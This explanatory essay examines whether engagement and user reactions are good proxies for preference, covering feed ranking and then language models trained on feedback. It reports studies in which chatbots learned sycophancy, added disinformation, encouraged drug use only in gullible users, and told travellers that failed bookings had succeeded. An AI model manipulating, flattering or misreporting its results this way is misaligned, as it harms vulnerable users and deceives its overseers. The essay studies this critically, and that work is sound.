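The wording of such polls may lower people's ratings of algorithmic feeds. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76% of people rated a chronological display as good, compared with 48% for an algorithm-based one. The survey described the chronological display as showing the newest posts first, and the algorithm-based one as considering the user's behaviour, the popularity of content and the engagement it receives. People rated these descriptions without seeing what each feed would show them. When participants in the Twitter audit rated actual tweets from both feeds in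 mixed order, the large preference for chronological feeds disappeared. The audit is better evidence of what people want to read. The polls may be more useful for learning whether people want a company to choose for them.

### How platforms changed their ranking

Changing the weight of a single signal can change which posts score highest, as Facebook's emoji reactions show. When the company reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, it counted a reaction such as "love" or "angry" as five likes and a substantial comment as 30, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Under these weights, a post with 300 likes and 150 angry reactions scores 1,050, more than a post with 1,000 likes.

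Facebook's researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the value of an angry reaction to that of four likes later in 2018, to 1.5 likes in April 2020 and to zero that September. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Angry reactions had apparently been a poor indicator of what kept people coming back. Facebook still counted the comments and shares that anger produces.

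A second approach is to survey users. A platform asks a small sample of them a question such as "How interested are you in this post?", trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the prediction to the post's score. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time".

Many platforms now do something similar. The industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on included people from seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, they agreed that answers to such surveys usually correlate with measures of whether content breaks a platform's rules or is otherwise harmful, and that using predicted answers in ranking can improve retention. A company that wants people to return therefore has a commercial reason to ask them what they like, even if some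 of them scroll less as a result.

One platform's predictions correlated with real answers at only about 0.2, but even a weak second signal can help if its errors differ from those of the first. When two signals are unrelated to each other, the best combination of them has a correlation with preference of

√(r₁² + r₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their separate correlations. Suppose predicted engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with what users want and the predicted survey answer has 0.2. Together they reach 0.36. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, choosing the best of 100 posts would then gain 0.90 standard deviations of preference instead of 0.75. In practice the two signals overlap, because people do enjoy much of what they engage with, and the gain would probably be smaller.

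Retention is a record of behaviour, so using it to choose between engagement and surveys judges both by behaviour. Ranking posts by survey answers would fail this test if it made users better informed but slightly less likely to come back.

X may promote provocative content less than it did when Epstein and colleagues collected their data. After they published their results, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said recommendations of such content had fallen by an order of magnitude, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). X had not formally responded to the study at the time, and outsiders would need to repeat the audit on the current feed to check Bier's figure.

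Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a Chrome extension, built by the same researchers, that lets users reorder their X feeds according to the values they say they hold. Epstein warns that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes. The re-ranked timelines in the Twitter audit suggest that this worry is realistic for politics, since users tended to remove their opponents along with the hostility. The researchers suggest that a feed could instead select posts that express values shared across political divides, which would require knowing how other people respond to a post as well as what one user asks for.

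## Language models trained on engagement and user reactions

Training a language model on people's reactions depends much more on engagement being a good proxy for preference than ranking a feed does. Ranking only chooses among existing posts, but training shifts the model towards writing whatever gets the best reactions, including kinds of text that nobody had posted before.

Language models can be trained on reactions from social media or from a chatbot's own users. Audience size and timing distort chatbot ratings much less than they distort likes, because someone who reacts to a chatbot's reply has usually just requested that reply. But a chatbot talks to one person at a time and can adapt to them, so it can win approval in ways a public post can't.

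### Learning to write posts from Bluesky

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a model on the engagement of real people on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Their system picks a news article and then finds posts that different users wrote about it, which gives several attempts at the same task. It scores each post as

9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

and subtracts the author's baseline, which is the average score of their last five posts with links. If an author usually scores 20 and this post scores 50, it counts as 30.

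Subtracting an account's baseline only partly corrects for audience size, because large accounts' scores also vary more. If an account that usually scores 2,000 gets 2,200, the post's adjusted score is 200, though it did only 10% better than usual. A post from an account that usually scores 20 could get ten times its usual score, 200, and have an adjusted score of only 180. Dividing by the baseline would avoid this. Authors with no history get a baseline of zero, so their posts keep the full raw score.

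Nobody on Bluesky reacted to the model's own posts. The system rewarded each new post for resembling successful old ones:

reward = the highest value of (similarity × success) among the old posts

Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, and success is the old post's score rescaled from 0 to 1. One viral post can distort this scale. If the scores run from −50 to 2,000, a post that beat its baseline by 100 has a success of only 0.07. The model would then earn far more by vaguely resembling the viral post (0.5 × 1 = 0.5) than by closely resembling the other one (0.9 × 0.07 = 0.06).

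The training was also unstable. After about 100 steps of an early run, all eight of the model's attempts at each task were identical, consisting of the article's title and a link. The method trains the model by comparing its attempts, so it learned nothing from identical ones. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for copying and repetition, but together these outweighed the rewards, and the model began reciting its instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

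Krishnan and Evans's final comparison covered six prompts. The share of complete posts rose from 67% to 100%, and a rating of "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5. They describe these as qualitative observations from a small sample. One post that they counted as a significant improvement was written as if by Apple ("We're thrilled to announce a major update to our iPhone lineup!"), although the task was to share an article about Apple.

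The study shows that public engagement can be turned into a training signal, and that a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) can learn the style of social media from it. The researchers left live posting for future work, so the study doesn't show that people would like or repost the model's posts. They also hadn't yet compared the method with simpler ones, such as imitating popular posts, so it's unclear whether the baselines helped.

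### Simulated readers and false details

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also studied social media posts, but with simulated readers. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different biographies. A model wrote two posts about a news article, each reader chose one, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Every reader compared both posts, so differences in exposure couldn't distort their choices as they distort likes.

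The models had instructions to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked their posts against the articles. After training with comments, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained version. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The paper's summary reports this as a 188.6% increase.

El and Zou also trained a Llama model, and repeated everything with readers defined by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies. The results of training with comments varied a lot:

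| Model | Simulated readers | Contests won against untrained model | Relative change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | 57.5% | +189% |
| Qwen3-8B | Demographic profiles | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biographies | 52.4% | −29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Demographic profiles | 55.8% | −3% |

Training for approval made Qwen less truthful but, if anything, made Llama more truthful. With the biographical readers, Llama's error rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the two models finished fairly close together. They may have converged on a similar style of post, with a similar number of errors.

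The simulated readers saw the posts but not the articles, so they could not penalise a wrong figure. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post said 80. That could be an exaggeration that training encouraged, or a slip. Fine-tuning a small model on its own writing might make it produce more errors whatever the readers prefer. Training another copy on randomly chosen posts would help separate the two explanations.

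El and Zou tested real people only on a sales task, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Approval from simulated customers therefore carried over to real ones in that task. It might carry over less well to news, since real readers sometimes know the facts, as El and Zou point out.

### Finding the users who are easily swayed

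A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Over several rounds, they had a chatbot talk with these users, then trained it to produce more of what the users had rated highly.

The researchers designed situations in which bad behaviour could earn a good rating. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. Others asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. Llama-3-8B at first behaved well almost all the time, because its developers had trained it for safety. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users to take drugs and telling travellers that their failed bookings had succeeded.

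In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the researchers then had only 2% of users do so, with descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the two groups' descriptions differed in other ways.

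To see why training produces this strategy, suppose that sensible advice earns a thumbs-up from 20% of the susceptible users and 80% of everyone else, while encouragement earns one from 90% of the susceptible users and 10% of everyone else.

| Strategy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Advise everyone sensibly | 78.8% |
| Encourage only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting wins by 1.4 percentage points, so a developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement. The danger grows if susceptible users also give more ratings than others, which seems possible because a small minority often supplies most of the reactions.

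Common safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training, up to 75% of the data, but this didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. It did improve scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the problem, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

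These results all come from simulated users in situations designed to invite manipulation, so they are weak evidence of how often real chatbots behave this way. The researchers argue that the effect requires only a small group of people who reward bad answers, which is plausible. It is less clear whether real users' ratings are frequent and consistent enough for a model to identify that group.

### Rewarding "love" reactions

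Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users would stay. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that a user loved was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This is only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may give more hearts.

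The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance of a love reaction, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had received one. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions Meta had seen when it tried those versions on users.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on love. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

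| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 280 more hearts per million replies. With the smaller weight, the margin of error on the 9.7% figure runs from about 1% to 19%.

The goodbyes come from users often giving a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model with the largest weight on love sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models trained for love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which also ends conversations early. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their replies hardly changed.

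Real users did give more hearts, as the reward model predicted, so this isn't the usual kind of reward model overoptimisation. Hearts didn't quite measure what Meta wanted to measure, and fresh data or a more accurate reward model wouldn't have solved that. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. They also found that it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

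The helpfulness measure is also a proxy. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators don't necessarily share users' priorities, so part of the 16% fall might not matter to users. It is hard to believe that this applies to the goodbyes. The team chose hearts for their link with retention, so comparing how many users came back would have been informative, but the reported test measured only the hearts.

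The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a vulnerable user might reward a harmful answer. The researchers report nothing like the manipulation in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but averages over a million prompts would be unlikely to reveal manipulation that affected very few people.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had changed the model's instructions in response, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

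OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjustments to memory and to how fresh the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings likely contributed, but this early assessment doesn't include an experiment with them removed, so nobody outside the company can say by how much.

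The failure of the checks is better documented. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and got good results from their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to catch a fault in those ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both the training and the trial.

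None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The company said it would add such tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

OpenAI did not say it would stop training on ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company was revising its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This addresses flattery that people enjoy at first and tire of later. It would do less for someone who keeps enjoying it, and satisfaction over months is much harder to trace to a particular reply.

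### Curated preferences as the main reward

Meta has since described a more cautious use of reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated aim was to increase engagement, but they decided against using real users' reactions as the main reward because the reactions stayed noisy after extensive filtering.

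The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also trained models to predict five reactions by real users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. It ended up using only continuation and thumbs-up, and only as extra scores when choosing which sample replies the chatbot should learn from. It didn't use any of the five as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of the biases it had found:

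- Users often give no rating to a clarifying question and a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on ratings prefers long answers to questions.
- Users tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to flatter.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies with the activity. A model can score well by recognising a romantic role-play, say, without judging the reply.
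- A user who was already happy with the conversation may approve of the latest reply whatever its quality.

The second is the same habit from which the other Meta chatbot learned to say goodbye. Correcting perfectly for exposure would not remove any of the four, since the user has read every reply in question.

In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users engaged with them. The share of replies that violated the character creators' instructions also fell, from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

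The exception was version 12, for which usage per active user fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on annotated conversations from real users had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized against the first model beyond the range where its scores were meaningful. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat a large gap between the two models' results as a warning.

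Careful annotation gave the team a cleaner signal but didn't prevent overoptimisation, so they still had to limit how much they optimised for it and check the results with real users. Correcting the reward doesn't always work either. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

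The trials can't distinguish a character that people value from one they can't stop using, and the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has the same problem. Nie and colleagues show that annotators' choices are better than raw reactions for increasing engagement, but not how much of that engagement users would want on reflection.

### Which comments Reddit's AI answers use

Votes can also shape what an AI system writes even when the system isn't trained on them. Reddit Answers, a search tool, finds Reddit discussions and combines selected comments into one answer. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) gave the tool 10,000 questions from 20 communities where people seek advice or support, asking each one three times. They compared the comments it used with the unused comments in the same discussions, which had votes from Reddit users.

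The tool strongly favoured comments that were already popular. The median comment it used had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the median comment it did not use. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those it used. The comments it used were also earlier, posted a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, against 5.9 hours for the rest. The selection therefore reflects the advantages of early posting and high position, along with any herding in the votes.

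The tool's taste in writing was close to the community's, but not identical:

| Style of comment | Votes from the community | Chance that Reddit Answers uses it |
|---|---|---|
| More formal | Higher | Higher |
| More personal experience | Lower | Lower |
| More positive emotion | Lower | Lower |
| More negative emotion | Slightly higher | No clear difference |
| More toxic | Slightly higher | No clear difference |

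Toxic comments get slightly more votes, which makes the tool more likely to use them, but among comments with similar votes, position and age, it is less likely to use the toxic ones. These effects seem to cancel out, which makes the tool's selection better than the votes in this respect. Comments about personal experience get fewer votes, and the tool tends to avoid them, but votes and position account for only 37% of that tendency. The tool would therefore underuse them even if they were equally popular.

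The tool then removes most of the remaining personal voice when it writes its answers. Words such as "I" and "my" make up 3.3% of the comments it quotes and 0.06% of its answers. Someone who asks what a diagnosis feels like may get a general recommendation based on one commenter's experience.

These are correlations, and the most popular comments may often be the most useful. Goyal and colleagues compared comments only within the same discussion, which rules out differences in topic, and their main results held up in further checks that accounted for how well comments answered the question. But in Reddit's mental health forums, upvote rankings hardly tracked the quality of advice, at least as ChatGPT-4 rated it. An answer built from top comments there will look like a consensus but may mostly reflect who replied first. The audit can't show whether Reddit's system uses vote counts directly,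 or whether Reddit trained any model on them.

### Engagement as one signal among several

Few developers would train a chatbot on reactions alone, so one could argue that, despite these cases, reactions do no harm as one limited signal among several. Reactions also contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. Annotators follow guidelines that may miss what users care about, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out.

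The evidence supports a version of this reply, but whether it holds depends on how the developer limits the signal. OpenAI's ratings and Meta's heart reactions were each already one signal among several. Even at a weight of 0.1, alongside weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the hearts nearly tripled the goodbyes and halved the follow-up questions.

A small weight is weaker protection than it looks. When a developer adds scores together, the weight fixes a rate of exchange between them, and a large enough gain on one can pay for any loss on another. Suppose a model chooses among three replies, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on predicted love:

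| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted love | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, correct answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The same answer, put more warmly | 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A loving goodbye | 0.2 | 6 | 0.74 |

The goodbye wins even though love has a small weight. If the developer instead requires helpfulness of at least 0.8 and uses love only to choose among the replies that pass, the warm answer wins. The warm answer would also win if the love score were capped at 2.

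Meta's experiment with hearts had even less protection than this, because the researchers applied each reward to its own set of prompts. In conversations scored for love, a needless goodbye therefore lost no points for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. Each training step applied only mild selection, choosing the best of four replies, but the researchers ran about 10,000 steps.

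CharacterFlywheel is the strongest case against the claim that engagement is a weak proxy for preference, but it isn't a clean test. It uses user reactions to help choose among sample replies, while most of the training signal comes from a separate reward. The team also changed many things between versions, so nobody can tell how much the reactions contributed, if anything.

Another option is to keep reactions out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a new version. Meta's love predictor forecast reactions well for ten versions that hadn't been trained on it, and choosing among ten versions optimizes for a proxy far less than thousands of training steps do. But a release test based on reactions can still pass a sycophantic model, as the GPT-4o update showed, so it needs to be paired with a test that doesn't depend on what users enjoyed.

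Neither approach protects a small group of users whose approval rewards bad answers, because harm to 2% of people barely changes an average. Developers would have to examine individual conversations, including those with atypical users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, language models used as judges could recognise blatant cases, such as encouraging drug use. They often missed subtler ones, such as a chatbot that talked travellers out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.
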